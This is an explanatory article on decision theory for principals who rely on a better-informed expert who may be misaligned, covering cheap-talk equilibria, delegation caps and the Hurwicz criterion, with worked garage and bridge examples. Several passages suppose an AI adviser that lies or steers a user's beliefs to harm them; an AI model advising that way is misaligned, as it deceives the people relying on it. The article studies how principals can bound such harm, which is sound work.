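# Acting on advice from an expert who may be misaligned

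## The problem: an expert who knows more and may want something else

Taking advice from an expert who knows more and may want something else is a distinct problem in economics and decision theory. Patients face it with doctors and investors with brokers, and both may now face it with AI systems. They cannot simply check the advice, since they would hardly need the expert if they could. Economists have studied the problem since the early 1980s, mostly as strategic communication and delegation, and in the last few years some have applied the same tools to artificial intelligence.

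People often rely on experts whose aims differ from their own. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2026) mentions the financial adviser who charges fees his clients would rather not pay, and the doctor who spends less time on a case than the patient would like. People still use them because their competence outweighs the difference in aims. Relying on an expert becomes a problem when that difference might be large, or when nobody can tell how large it is.

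### The terms, at a garage

A car owner hears a grinding noise and drives to a garage. She is the *principal*, the decision maker who bears the consequences. The mechanic is the *expert*, the better-informed party who advises or decides. The *state* is the fact that determines which action is best, in this case whether the brake pads are worn, which only the mechanic can see.

Suppose she knows that 30 in 100 cars like hers have worn pads. That 30% is her *prior belief*. What the mechanic tells her, true or false, is his *report*, and what she believes after hearing it is her *posterior belief*. Suppose also that nine in ten garages are honest and the tenth tells every customer the pads are worn. Out of 100 such cars, the 30 with worn pads get the report "worn" at any garage. Of the 70 with sound pads, seven go to a dishonest garage and get the same report. So "worn" is true in 30 of 37 cases,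 and her posterior belief that her pads are worn is about 81%.

There are two ways to describe how the mechanic may be misaligned. The first is a *bias*, written b, which is the distance between the action he wants and the action that is best for her. If it is best for her to replace the pads when they are down to 3 millimetres, and he would like to do it at 4 because he earns on every job, then b is 1 millimetre. The second is for when she doesn't know whether he is biased at all. It is an *alignment probability*, written α, which is the probability that he reports truthfully in her interest. In the example, α is 0.9.

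*Commitment* is her ability to bind herself to a response before she hears the report. For example, she might sign a job card that rules out any work above 200 pounds without a second quotation. The limit works only if she will stick to it when the mechanic calls to say she urgently needs a repair costing 250 pounds.

The word "agent" means different things in the original papers. In *Robust Trust*, Dworczak and Smolin (2026) use it for the person who decides, while Herrmann and colleagues use it for the expert.

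### Act on all of it, on none of it, or on part

The simplest response is to act on all the advice, which amounts to letting the expert decide. This is hard to beat when the expert knows much more and wants nearly the same things. But superior knowledge alone does not justify it, as a small example from Herrmann and colleagues shows. A box holds −5, 3 or 8, with equal probability. Alice can open it and take what is inside, or leave it shut and get nothing. On her own, she opens it and expects 2. Bob has learned one value that the box does not hold. If Alice knew what Bob knows, she would open the box unless the excluded value was 8, and she would expect 2.33 on average.

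However, Bob gets either 4 more or 3 less than Alice from an open box, each with probability one half. If he gets 4 more, he always opens it, and Alice again expects 2. If he gets 3 less, he opens it only when he has ruled out the −5, and she expects 1.83. If she lets him decide, she therefore expects 1.92, slightly less than she would get without him, because his different preferences lose her more than the third of a point she gains from his knowledge.

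The problem is worse if the expert is outright hostile. *Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) covers a learner who fully trusts an expert and so treats each of the expert's examples as a sample of the best behaviour. According to the paper, an expert who supplies true examples only some of the time and misleading ones otherwise can steer the learner's beliefs in a harmful direction.

At the other extreme, the principal ignores the expert and acts on her prior belief. He then can't hurt her, but she also gains nothing from what he knows. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) describes the choice to use an AI system as a tradeoff between risking this harm and forgoing this knowledge. The paper also distinguishes misalignment from ordinary error. Better information mostly helps when a system is merely inaccurate, but the information that would let a misaligned system pick out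 the patients who need a treatment also lets it pick out those the treatment will harm.

Between the extremes, she can follow the advice within limits. She might let the expert choose any action from a permitted set. Or she might accept his reported beliefs when they fall inside a trust region and treat more extreme reports as if they lay on its boundary. Both approaches limit how much a report can influence her.

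### An illustration with two states

A numerical example shows the gain from a limit. Suppose the state is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the expert knows which. He reports the true state with probability 0.8 and the wrong one otherwise. The principal chooses any number between 0 and 1 as her action, much as a grower might choose what share of an orchard to cover on a night when frost is possible. Her loss is the square of the distance between her action and the state, so it is 1 if she is completely wrong and 1/4 if she chooses 1/2.

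If she trusts him fully, she plays the number he reports. She loses nothing when he is truthful and 1 when he lies, so her expected loss is 0.20. If she ignores him, her best action is 0.5, and she loses 0.25 in either state.

Now suppose she acts as if each report were only 80% certain, choosing 0.8 on a report of 1 and 0.2 on a report of 0. She misses by 0.2 and loses 0.04 when he tells the truth, and misses by 0.8 and loses 0.64 when he lies. Her expected loss is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, lower than under either extreme. Compared with trusting him fully, she loses 0.04 more in the likely case that he tells the truth and 0.36 less if he lies.

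The choice of 0.8 was no accident. Let c be the cap, so that she plays c on a report of 1 and 1 − c on a report of 0. Her expected loss is

L(c) = α(1 − c)² + (1 − α)c².

Its derivative is 2(c − α), which is zero at c = α, so the best cap equals the alignment probability. Putting c = α back into the formula gives a loss of α(1 − α). Bayes' rule gives the same cap. With equal prior odds, her posterior belief in the reported state is α, and under squared loss the best action equals the posterior belief.

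| Alignment probability α | Full trust, 1 − α | Ignoring him | Best cap, α(1 − α) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.09 |

The cap beats full trust by (1 − α)² and beats ignoring the expert by (α − ½)². In the row for 0.7, full trust gives a loss of 0.30 and ignoring him gives 0.25, so a principal who thinks she must either believe him or dismiss him will dismiss him. With the cap, she could have used his advice to reduce her loss to 0.21.

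So far, the expert has been equivalent to an instrument that gives the wrong reading one time in five. That comparison fails when α is below ½. She could still use an instrument that is wrong 70% of the time by reversing its readings, but this doesn't work on an expert who is misaligned with probability 0.7, because he need not lie every time. If he lies five times out of seven when he is misaligned, exactly half of all reports are true and she learns nothing. The rule "cap equals α" therefore holds against an adversary only when α is above ½. At or below that point, she can guarantee herself at most 0.25, and Dworczak and Smolin prove for two-state problems in general that she should then ignore him.

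### Worst cases and the Hurwicz criterion

The last step used *worst-case reasoning*, which recent work on misaligned AI relies on heavily. The principal may have a fair idea of how likely the expert is to be on her side but no idea what he will do if he is not. He might always lie, lie only when it matters, or merely be lazy. Under worst-case reasoning, she judges each rule by its expected payoff if everything she is unsure of turns out as badly as her assumptions allow, and picks the rule with the highest such payoff.

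Carried through without any probabilities, the method is useless here. If the expert may be hostile and she gives no weight to the chance that he is not, the best cap is one half and no expert is ever worth hearing. The repair comes from Leonid Hurwicz, a Polish-American economist who later shared the Nobel prize. As *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) recounts, he proposed a new rule in 1951 for situations in which the evidence is too sparse to support probabilities at all. In the formula that *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020) gives, each option gets the score

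α × (best-case payoff) + (1 − α) × (worst-case payoff),

and the decision maker takes the option with the highest score. For Hurwicz the weight was something she picks for herself. At 1 she looks only at the best that could happen, and at 0 only at the worst.

Dworczak and Smolin keep the weighted sum and read α as the probability of alignment. With probability α the expert is truthful, and with probability 1 − α he does whatever hurts the principal most under the rule she has chosen. In the illustration, for any cap of at least one half, the best case is a truthful report, with payoff −(1 − c)², and the worst case is a lie, with payoff −c². The Hurwicz score is then −L(c), the negative of the expected loss, and the best cap is again 0.8. Her expected loss is now at most 0.16, and it is only 0.10 if the misaligned expert reports at random instead of lying. Dworczak and Smolin stress that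 the worst-case assumption reflects the principal's inability to rule out any output and need not imply a belief that a misaligned AI intends harm.

Fudenberg and Liang's weight, η, applies to the worst case, so their η of 0.2 corresponds to an α of 0.8. Their best and worst cases also cover what the designer does not know about the patients, so η is better read as her overall caution than as the probability that the AI is misaligned.

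Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, notes that the criterion breaks a compelling principle: an option that is never worse than another, and sometimes better, should rank above it. Suppose one option yields 2, 1 and 1 in three possible states and another yields 2, 2 and 1. They have the same best and worst cases, so they get the same score, though nobody would choose the first. A cleverer formula would not fix this problem. Arrow and Hurwicz (2011), in *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance*, first printed in 1972, set out to characterise choice under complete ignorance, and Hurwicz's axioms force a rule to depend only on the best and worst cases. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz thinks that all rules for deciding without probabilities are terrible, and takes this as a reason why a rational person always assigns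 probabilities.

The first complaint keeps some force when the expert may be misaligned. Two rules may do equally well against a truthful expert and equally well against a hostile one, and they will then get the same score even if one does much better against an expert who is merely careless. A sensible principal would break the tie herself. Schwarz's complaint loses most of its force, because a certain kind of probabilist would choose the worst-case rule anyway. Dworczak and Smolin show that when there are finitely many possible signals, there is always a rule with the best guarantee that is also the ordinary best response to one particular belief about how a misaligned expert behaves. In the illustration, that belief is that he always lies. One can dispute this belief as pessimistic, but it does assign probabilities to the expert's behavior.

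### Three questions that separate the cases

The best response in the illustration was a cap. Under other assumptions, it may be a coarse reading of the advice, a quota, or a simple choice of whether to trust the expert. Which response is best depends mostly on three things.

The principal may know the expert's bias exactly, as with a salesman whose commission is published. She may instead know which motives are possible and how common each one is, but not which of them he has. Or she may know only the probability that he is aligned. The older models mostly assume a known bias, which Herrmann and colleagues call unrealistic for AI systems. Even when the bias is known, knowing it helps less than one might expect. A bathroom scale that reads two kilos heavy is easy to correct, but an expert who expects the correction can exaggerate more to offset it.

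In the illustration, it makes no difference whether the decision-maker can commit to her rule in advance, because playing 0.8 is still her best choice after she hears a report of 1. The car owner does need a way to commit. When the mechanic calls about a £250 repair that is probably necessary, paying looks right, and a garage that foresees this will report many repairs at that price. When the best rule requires the decision-maker to reject advice she would gladly follow at the time, the rule's value depends on whether something makes her keep to it.

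How closely the principal should follow the expert also depends on whether she can take an intermediate action. The grower could cover four fifths of the orchard, but some choices, such as whether to operate on a patient, are all or nothing. Suppose the principal in the illustration can choose only 0 or 1, and that she follows the expert with probability q and does the opposite otherwise. Her expected loss is 0.8(1 − q) + 0.2q, or 0.8 − 0.6q. This falls as q rises, so she should always do what he says, even though the expert and the 0.8 are unchanged.

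## An adviser with a known bias whom nothing binds

A town treasurer has to decide how much to spend on repairing a bridge. The town's engineer has inspected it and knows the right sum, which could be anything from nothing to £1 million. He likes well-built bridges, so whatever the right sum is, he wants her to spend £50,000 more. She knows about this bias but can't check his figures, and he faces no penalty for giving a false one. After hearing him, she will spend whatever she thinks best.

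*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) sets out the classic model of this kind of biased advice. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) gives spending on a public project as a typical application, and notes that Green and Stokey independently circulated a similar model in 1981. The expert observes the state and sends a report. The principal infers what she can about the state from the report and takes the action that is best for her. The report is *cheap talk*, meaning that sending it does not directly affect the expert's payoff and she cannot verify it. The model is used to study what happens in *equilibrium*, when neither of them could do better by changing only their own behavior.

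The treasurer and the engineer want partly the same thing. Both want to spend more when a bridge is in worse condition, and he doesn't want her to spend £900,000 on a bridge that needs £100,000. Without this overlap, she could learn nothing from his advice. Sobel's example of this is a job applicant who wants a higher wage whatever his ability. Every applicant says whatever brings the highest wage, so in equilibrium they all get the same wage.

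### Why honesty unravels

The treasurer can't simply take £50,000 off whatever sum the engineer names, because he would expect the correction and add £100,000.

No code, however clever, would let her work out the exact need every time. If one did, an engineer whose bridge needs £400,000 could send the report that goes with £450,000 and get exactly the sum he wants, so her decoding would be wrong. Crawford (2017), in *Modeling Strategic Communication*, makes the same argument by contradiction. If the principal followed the advice exactly, the expert would slant it, and then she should not follow it. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) notes that in the standard version of the model, which the calculation below uses, full honesty is possible only if the bias is exactly zero.

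That result depends on the expert being able to exaggerate slightly. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, gives an example with only four possible states, 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, and a bias of 3/16. If the principal believed every report, an expert who saw 0 would report 1/4, because the principal's action would miss the expert's ideal by 1/16 instead of 3/16. If the bias were below 1/8, half the gap between states, the same lie would miss his ideal by more than the truth would, so he would be honest.

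### Why reports sort states into intervals

Suppose the treasurer spends £300,000 after some reports and £733,000 after others. The engineer prefers whichever sum is closer to his own ideal. Since his ideal rises with the need, he is indifferent between the two sums at one level of need. Below that level he wants her to spend £300,000, and above it £733,000. The same holds for any two sums she might spend. The bridges that lead to a given sum therefore form a single interval of need, and she learns from a report only which interval the bridge is in.

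The number of intervals is also finite. Wolitzky shows that at the borderline between two sums, the principal's ideal and the expert's ideal both lie between them. The two sums must therefore be at least as far apart as the bias, so only a limited number of sums fit into the range.

The engineer can use other words to mean "the second interval". In *On the Price of Transparency* (2023), the expert names a random figure from the right interval, which the paper calls telling a half-truth. Dean (2017) remarks in *Cheap Talk* that the names of football teams would work just as well.

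### Where the cut points fall

We can find the intervals by measuring money in millions of pounds and assuming that the state θ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If the principal takes action a, she loses (a − θ)² and the expert loses (a − θ − b)². If she knows only that θ lies between two cut points, her best action is their midpoint.

Take three neighbouring cut points, t₍ᵢ₋₁₎, tᵢ and t₍ᵢ₊₁₎. An expert who sees a state of exactly tᵢ must be indifferent between the action for the interval below and the action for the interval above. His ideal, tᵢ + b, must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints:

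tᵢ + b = ½ × [(t₍ᵢ₋₁₎ + tᵢ)/2 + (tᵢ + t₍ᵢ₊₁₎)/2].

Multiplying by 4 and rearranging gives

t₍ᵢ₊₁₎ − tᵢ = (tᵢ − t₍ᵢ₋₁₎) + 4b.

Each interval is longer than the one below it by 4b. If two neighbouring intervals had the same length, the cut point would lie halfway between the two actions, and an expert who wants b more would choose the higher one. He is indifferent only if the higher action moves up by 2b. That action is the midpoint of its interval, so the interval has to grow by 4b.

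If the first interval has length ℓ, then N intervals have a total length of Nℓ + 2N(N − 1)b, which must equal 1. There is room for a first interval of positive length only if

2N(N − 1)b < 1.

The engineer's bias of £50,000 makes b equal to 0.05. The left-hand side is 0.6 for three intervals and 1.2 for four, so he can convey at most three intervals. The first has length (1 − 0.6)/3, or about 0.133, and the second and third are longer than the first by 0.2 and 0.4.

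| What the bridge needs | What the treasurer spends | Width of the interval |
|---|---|---|
| Up to £133,000 | £67,000 | £133,000 |
| £133,000 to £467,000 | £300,000 | £333,000 |
| Over £467,000 | £733,000 | £533,000 |

An engineer whose bridge needs £467,000 would like her to spend £517,000. That is £217,000 from both the middle sum and the top one, so he is indifferent between them, as he should be.

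### What the vagueness costs

When the state is uniform on an interval of length ℓ, its variance is ℓ²/12, and this is the principal's expected loss if she plays the midpoint. The state falls in that interval with probability ℓ. Her overall loss is therefore the sum of ℓ³/12 over all the intervals. With b = 0.05 this is

(0.0024 + 0.0370 + 0.1517)/12 ≈ 0.0159.

If she ignored the engineer and always spent £500,000, her loss would be 1/12, or 0.0833. His advice reduces her typical error (the square root of the loss) from £289,000 to £126,000.

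There is also a general formula. The i-th interval has length 1/N + dᵢ, where dᵢ = 4b(i − (N + 1)/2). These deviations are symmetric around zero, so they sum to zero and so do their cubes. Their squares sum to 4b²N(N² − 1)/3. Cubing the lengths, adding them up and dividing by 12 leaves

L = 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

The first term is what she would lose if the N intervals were equal, and the second is the extra loss because they are unequal. For the treasurer, the terms are 0.0093 and 0.0067.

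The engineer's loss is larger than hers by b², which makes it 0.0184. His bias doesn't get him more money on average, because she allows for it. Over all possible bridges she spends an average of £500,000, which is also the average need. If he could bind himself to tell the truth, she would lose nothing and he would lose only b², or 0.0025. Crawford makes the general point that the vagueness leaves both sides worse off than such a promise would. But the engineer can't make the promise credible, because he would want to break it once he had seen the bridge.

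### A limit that nobody chose

The treasurer has not restricted the engineer's advice. She would gladly take an exact figure and act on it, but she can't rely on his because she knows what he wants. If the bridge needs £600,000 and he truthfully says so, she still spends £733,000, because he would have every reason to say the same about a bridge that needed £550,000.

She loses detail across the whole range. Even at the bottom, she can't tell a bridge that needs £20,000 from one that needs £120,000. But she loses the most detail in the direction of his bias, which is towards spending, and the top interval alone covers more than half of all possible bridges. When he says that a bridge needs very little, she can believe him and estimate the amount fairly precisely, but when he says that it needs a lot, she learns only that it needs more than £467,000.

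With commitment she could do better, as the next section shows.

### How the advice improves as the bias shrinks

| Bias b | Most intervals possible | Principal's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0.0833 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.0608 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.0308 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.0159 |
| 0.02 | 5 | 0.0065 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 |

An expert whose bias is a quarter of the range or more can convey nothing. For the smallest biases in the table, the loss is roughly a third of the bias. *Linguistic Indirectness in Public Cheap-Talk Games* (2025) uses the same thresholds to explain why people speak more vaguely in front of others. In its model, witnesses add to the speaker's effective bias, which reduces the number of intervals.

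Crawford and Sobel prove two results of this kind for more general preferences. Before the expert sees the state, both sides prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals to any other. If they play it, the principal's expected payoff rises as the two sides' preferences move closer together.

Both results need a further assumption, which Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022) call the regularity condition in *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games*. Starting from 0, the first cut point determines all the later ones through the indifference condition. The regularity condition holds if raising the first cut point always raises all the later ones. Each possible number of intervals then has exactly one equilibrium outcome. The uniform case satisfies the condition. *Strategic information transmission and stochastic orders* (Szalay, 2012) shows that, for a class of preferences, the outcome is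 also unique whenever the logarithm of the state's probability density is concave.

The words "before the expert sees the state" matter because the finest partition is better only on average over all the bridges he might have found. If the bridge happens to need £500,000, both of them would be better off had she ignored him, since she would have spent exactly the right sum instead of £733,000.

A less biased engineer gives the treasurer more information overall, but not about every distinction. With a bias of 0.04, a fourth interval is just possible, and the cut points move to 0.01, 0.18 and 0.51. The treasurer's loss falls to 0.0132, but she can no longer tell a £100,000 repair from a £150,000 one, which she could do when the engineer was more biased. A principal who cared mainly about that distinction might prefer the more biased engineer.

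The finite number of intervals depends on the bias having the same direction throughout. If the engineer instead wants to spend less than the principal does on sound bridges and more on bad ones, they agree somewhere in between. *Pricing for Information Revelation in Demand Response* (2026) applies to this case the known result that an equilibrium with infinitely many messages exists when the expert's ideal is more extreme than the principal's at both ends.

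Crawford and Sobel's theorem holds, but their original proof had a flaw that went uncorrected in print for decades. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) gives a counterexample to some statements in the proof that partition equilibria exist, and supplies a correct version. Wolitzky places the error in the step claiming that if an equilibrium with N intervals exists, so does one with N − 1. In the uniform case, this claim follows directly from the formula for the interval lengths.

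### More than one equilibrium

The engineer can convey three intervals, but nothing in the model guarantees that he will. In another equilibrium he conveys only two, divided at £400,000, and the treasurer loses 0.0233. In a third, which economists call *babbling*, he conveys nothing and she loses the full 0.0833. If she ignores everything he says, he has no reason to choose his words with care, and if his words are arbitrary, she is right to ignore them. Crawford (1998), in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk*, points out that babbling remains an equilibrium even when the two sides want exactly the same thing.

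Most applications assume the finest partition. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) tests language models in the expert's role and uses this partition as a benchmark, because a model that conveys more intervals reveals more than any such equilibrium allows.

Sobel describes a better reason for this choice than convenience, which he developed with Chen and Kartik. Suppose the bridge needs nothing and the engineer could prove it. If he did, she would spend nothing, £50,000 less than he wants. In the three-interval equilibrium she spends £67,000 on such a bridge, only £17,000 more than he wants, so he would rather keep quiet. She would spend £200,000 with two intervals and £500,000 with babbling, and in both cases he would rather prove that the bridge is sound. It seems natural for her to believe an admission that goes against his known bias, and if she does, only the three-interval equilibrium survives.

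A similar argument at the top of the range would rule out too many equilibria. Suppose the engineer could say "this one needs more than £756,000" and she believed him and spent £878,000. An engineer would prefer this to the usual £733,000 exactly when the statement was true. Joseph Farrell proposed a test that an equilibrium fails if a believable new statement of this kind is available. Every equilibrium of this model fails the test, and Sobel sides with critics who find it too strict.

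Gordon and colleagues start from the fact that people usually share a language. They assume that both sides understand messages as ranked, so that a stronger warning never means a sounder bridge. If each side keeps adjusting to the other, and the regularity condition holds, they end up at the finest partition, with the engineer using only the strongest warnings. If he had ten grades, from "sound" to "about to collapse", he would use the top three, and the treasurer would respond to the eighth by spending £67,000.

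## The same adviser given a permitted range of decisions

Suppose the town council passes a standing order that lets the engineer choose what to spend on each bridge from a set of sums the treasurer fixes in advance. She must sign for whatever he picks. This commitment is the only change. His bias is still £50,000, and the need is still equally likely to be anything up to £1 million.

Economists call this the *delegation problem*. Bengt Holmström posed it in 1977 and developed it in *On The Theory of Delegation* (1984). The principal chooses a set of permitted actions, and the expert, who knows the state of the world, picks the one he likes best. She can't pay him to be candid or fine him for exaggerating, so she can influence his choice only by leaving actions out of the set.

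### Why a binding rule amounts to a menu

The treasurer might prefer to keep the decision herself. She could ask for a report and bind herself to a formula that turns each report into a sum of money. But Ball and Gao (2023) note in *Benefiting from Bias* that such a formula can do nothing that a menu can't, unless it involves chance. The engineer knows the formula, so he can choose the sum he likes best from those it can produce and send a report that leads to it, just as he would choose from a menu of those sums.

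A formula that takes £50,000 off his figure, for instance, still lets him spend whatever he likes, because he will add £50,000 to the figure he gives. Once she has committed herself, she can gain only by ruling out some sums, not by discounting his figures.

Without commitment, she spends £67,000, £300,000 or £733,000 in the most informative cheap-talk equilibrium. If she instead committed to a menu of just those three sums and let him choose, he would pick the same one for each bridge. She can therefore do at least as well with commitment as without it, and she will do better if some other menu gives her a better result than this one.

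### Where the cap belongs

With no restriction, the engineer spends θ + b on a bridge that needs θ. The overspend is always b, so the treasurer's loss is b², or 0.0025 when money is measured in millions of pounds.

Suppose she forbids sums in the middle of the range, between £300,000 and £500,000. An engineer who wants a sum in this gap moves to the nearer end. He moves down as often as up, so on average he still overspends by £50,000, but he now also misses his own target by up to £100,000. If the gap has width 2g, her expected loss on the affected bridges rises from b² to b² + g²/3, here from 0.0025 to 0.0058.

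A cap on spending offsets the engineer's bias, because it makes him spend less whenever he wants to exceed it. A minimum would push up the spending of someone who already spends too much.

Let c be the cap. On a bridge that needs less than c − b, the engineer gets his ideal sum and she loses b². On any other bridge he spends c and she loses (c − θ)². Adding up over all bridges gives

L(c) = b²(c − b) + [b³ + (1 − c)³]/3.

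The derivative is b² − (1 − c)², which is zero at c = 1 − b. The best cap is therefore 0.95, or £950,000. Her loss is then

L = b²(1 − 2b) + (2/3)b³ = b² − (4/3)b³ ≈ 0.00233.

The engineer chooses freely on bridges that need up to £900,000 and spends the cap of £950,000 on the rest, which need that much on average. Ball and Gao explain that the cap should equal the average need among the bridges it affects. If it were higher, she would overspend on those bridges on average, and if it were lower, she would underspend.

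Each extra pound of bias lowers the best cap by a pound. When the bias reaches half the range, the cap is £500,000. The engineer never wants less than that, so he always spends it, and she might as well decide without him.

### What her commitment is worth

| Arrangement, with b = 0.05 | Treasurer's loss | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| She ignores the engineer | 0.0833 | £289,000 |
| He advises and nothing binds her | 0.0159 | £126,000 |
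| He spends whatever he likes | 0.0025 | £50,000 |
| He spends whatever he likes up to £950,000 | 0.0023 | £48,000 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from letting him decide. The cap takes only another 7% off her loss.

Under the cap she spends £545,000 on average, £45,000 more than under cheap talk, and in return the spending closely follows the need. The engineer prefers the cap too, because his loss falls from 0.0184 to 0.0003.

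Dessein (2002) made this comparison for the general case in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, and showed that a principal would rather hand the decision to a better-informed expert than ask for his advice, as long as their conflict is not too large relative to her uncertainty. In the uniform case, the cheap-talk loss with N intervals includes the term b²(N² − 1)/3. If the expert conveys any information, N is at least 2, so this term alone is at least b², which is the whole loss under full delegation. So whenever biased advice conveys any information, a principal who could bind herself to follow it would do better than one who keeps correcting for the bias.

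| Bias b | Cheap talk | Full delegation | Best cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0159 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 |
| 0.10 | 0.0308 | 0.0100 | 0.0087 |
| 0.20 | 0.0608 | 0.0400 | 0.0293 |
| 0.30 | 0.0833 | 0.0900 | 0.0540 |
| 0.40 | 0.0833 | 0.1600 | 0.0747 |
| 0.50 | 0.0833 | 0.2500 | 0.0833 |

The cap matters more as the bias grows. At a bias of 0.30, the expert can convey nothing by cheap talk, and letting him decide freely is worse for the principal than ignoring him. Capping his decisions at 0.70 still removes about a third of the loss she would have without him.

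Better communication could not replace the commitment. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009) prove in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* that the treasurer would still lose at least b(1 − b)/3 with an ideal neutral mediator, who hears the engineer's report and recommends a sum that she is free to reject. For her this is 0.0158, barely below the 0.0159 she loses by talking to him directly. In *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy*, a senior official with the opposite bias passes on a junior's advice, and this reverses Dessein's conclusion for some biases. By the same bound, this reversal can happen in the uniform case only when b exceeds a quarter, and even then a cap would do better.

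Goltsman and colleagues also show that a principal who can commit to a decision rule should not use lotteries, in which a report leads to one of several sums by chance, if the state is uniformly distributed. Suppose the treasurer wants to spend £10,000 less than the engineer would like on every bridge that needs up to £300,000. The engineer will exaggerate what each bridge needs to get the money back, unless she makes the higher sums riskier. She must then keep that risk for all bridges that need more than £300,000 as well. The trimming lowers her average loss by about 0.0003, but the risk raises it by at least 0.0051.

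### Keeping her word

When the engineer picks £400,000, the treasurer knows that the bridge needs only £350,000, but she has to sign anyway. If he expected her to cut the sum, he would ask for more, and they would be back to vague advice. When he picks the cap of £950,000, she learns only that the bridge needs at least £900,000. She would choose to spend exactly £950,000 on such a bridge, so it is easy for her to refuse to go higher. It is harder for her to sign for sums below the cap, because she knows they are too high.

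A council's standing order can make the treasurer keep her word, and so can the prospect of future bridges. *Relational Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2004) studies a long-lived principal who meets a series of short-lived experts and keeps her promises only for the sake of future dealings. It finds that when the experts' biases are small, a cap is the best arrangement for almost all distributions of the state. The treasurer would probably find such a promise easy to keep. She gains 0.0025 by cutting one payment, but if every later engineer hears of it and goes back to vague advice, she loses an extra 0.0136 on each later bridge. She does better to keep her word if, after each bridge, there is at least a one-in-six chance of another.

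Letting the engineer choose but keeping a right of veto may be less safe than it seems. Dessein finds that a veto usually makes the principal worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme. This is probably because an expert who fears a refusal chooses his proposal partly to avoid one, so it depends less on what he knows.

Dessein's comparison assumes that the principal knows the expert's bias. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, point out that either arrangement can be better when the conflict depends on something only the expert knows. They tested such a case in the laboratory. A manager had to choose one of three projects, A, B or C, and only a worker knew which of four states held. In three states both wanted the same project. In the fourth the manager wanted A, the worker wanted C, and B was a compromise. The manager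 could ask for a message and decide herself, or pick a set of projects and let the worker choose from it.

In theory, a manager who delegates should allow all three projects if the chance of agreement is above 70%, only A and B if it is between 52% and 70%, and only A below that. Removing C leaves her worse off when C is best for both, but in the conflict state it makes the worker choose B instead. As predicted, managers who delegated allowed fewer projects when conflict was more likely. But managers were not significantly more likely to delegate when interests were better aligned, and many kept the decision and relied on workers' messages. Relying on messages worked better than the simplest equilibria predict, because workers nearly always told the truth when they had no reason to lie.

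### When the menu should have gaps

The argument against a gap in the middle relied on the uniform distribution, under which the engineer moves down as often as up. If slightly cheaper bridges are much more common than slightly more expensive ones, he will mostly move down, and a gap can then reduce his overspending.

Jia (2026), in *Random Cap*, gives an extreme example. In the treasurer's terms, half of all bridges need £400,000, the other half need £900,000, and the engineer wants £100,000 more than each bridge needs. She lets him choose only between those two sums. For a cheaper bridge he would like £500,000, so he takes £400,000, the closer of the two, and she gets the right sum every time. The best cap, £900,000, would let him spend £500,000 on each cheaper bridge, giving her an average loss of 0.005. Jia shows that the two-sum menu also beats the best cap when any level of need is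 possible but most bridges need close to one of those two sums.

Ball and Gao use a condition that rules out such cases. With a constant bias b, an interval is best if the probability density of the state never falls at a proportional rate faster than 1/b. For the treasurer, the frequency of bridges must never fall by more than 2% for each extra £1,000 of need. The condition is easier to meet when the bias is small. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (Kleiner, 2025) shows that an interval is also best if the logarithm of the density is concave, as it is for uniform and normal distributions.

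Gaps in the permitted range can also help when the adviser's bias varies with the state. For example, a timid engineer might want to spend £500,000 on an average bridge, and only 20p more or less for each pound that a bridge's need is above or below average. If the treasurer lets him choose freely, he spends between £400,000 and £600,000 on every bridge, and her loss is 0.0533. If she allows only £250,000 or £750,000, he chooses the lower sum when the bridge needs less than £500,000 and the higher one when it needs more, and her loss falls to 0.0208. But his spending then typically misses his own ideal by £202,000, compared with £58,000 if she ignored him and spent £500,000 every time.

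Melumad and Shibano (1991), in *Communication in Settings with No Transfers*, found that when the two sides disagree enough, communication helps the decision maker and hurts the expert. They also show that the best binding rule then jumps from one action to another. Ball and Gao summarise the result for uniformly distributed states: permitting an interval of actions is best if the expert's bias changes little with the state, and permitting just two actions is best if it changes enough. Ball and Gao's own condition guarantees that an interval is best if the expert's ideal amount rises by more than 50p for each extra pound of need. The timid engineer's rises by much less, so the guarantee does not cover that case.

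Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal Delegation*, characterise the best permitted set for general distributions of the state and any bias that varies continuously with it. An interval is best when the expert's preferences are sufficiently aligned with the principal's. This helps to explain why spending limits are so common, since people seldom delegate to someone whose preferences are very different from their own. The interval result also depends on a continuum of states. Anesi and Seidmann (2009), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, find that the best sets have a different structure when the number of states is finite, though they approach Holmström's as that number grows.

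So far we have assumed that the engineer has already inspected the bridge. If he hasn't, and inspecting it takes effort, the treasurer has another reason to leave a gap in the menu. Without an inspection, he would pick £550,000, which is the average need plus his bias. If that sum is on the menu, he loses little by not inspecting. Ball and Gao show that, when the bias is small, the best menu excludes sums around the one he would choose uninformed, which gives him more reason to inspect. Over a range of effort levels, the treasurer even prefers a slightly biased engineer to an unbiased one. Without an inspection, an unbiased engineer would choose the same sum as she would, so removing it hurts her as much as him. If he is slightly biased, their choices differ, and she can penalise him for not inspecting with less harm to herself.

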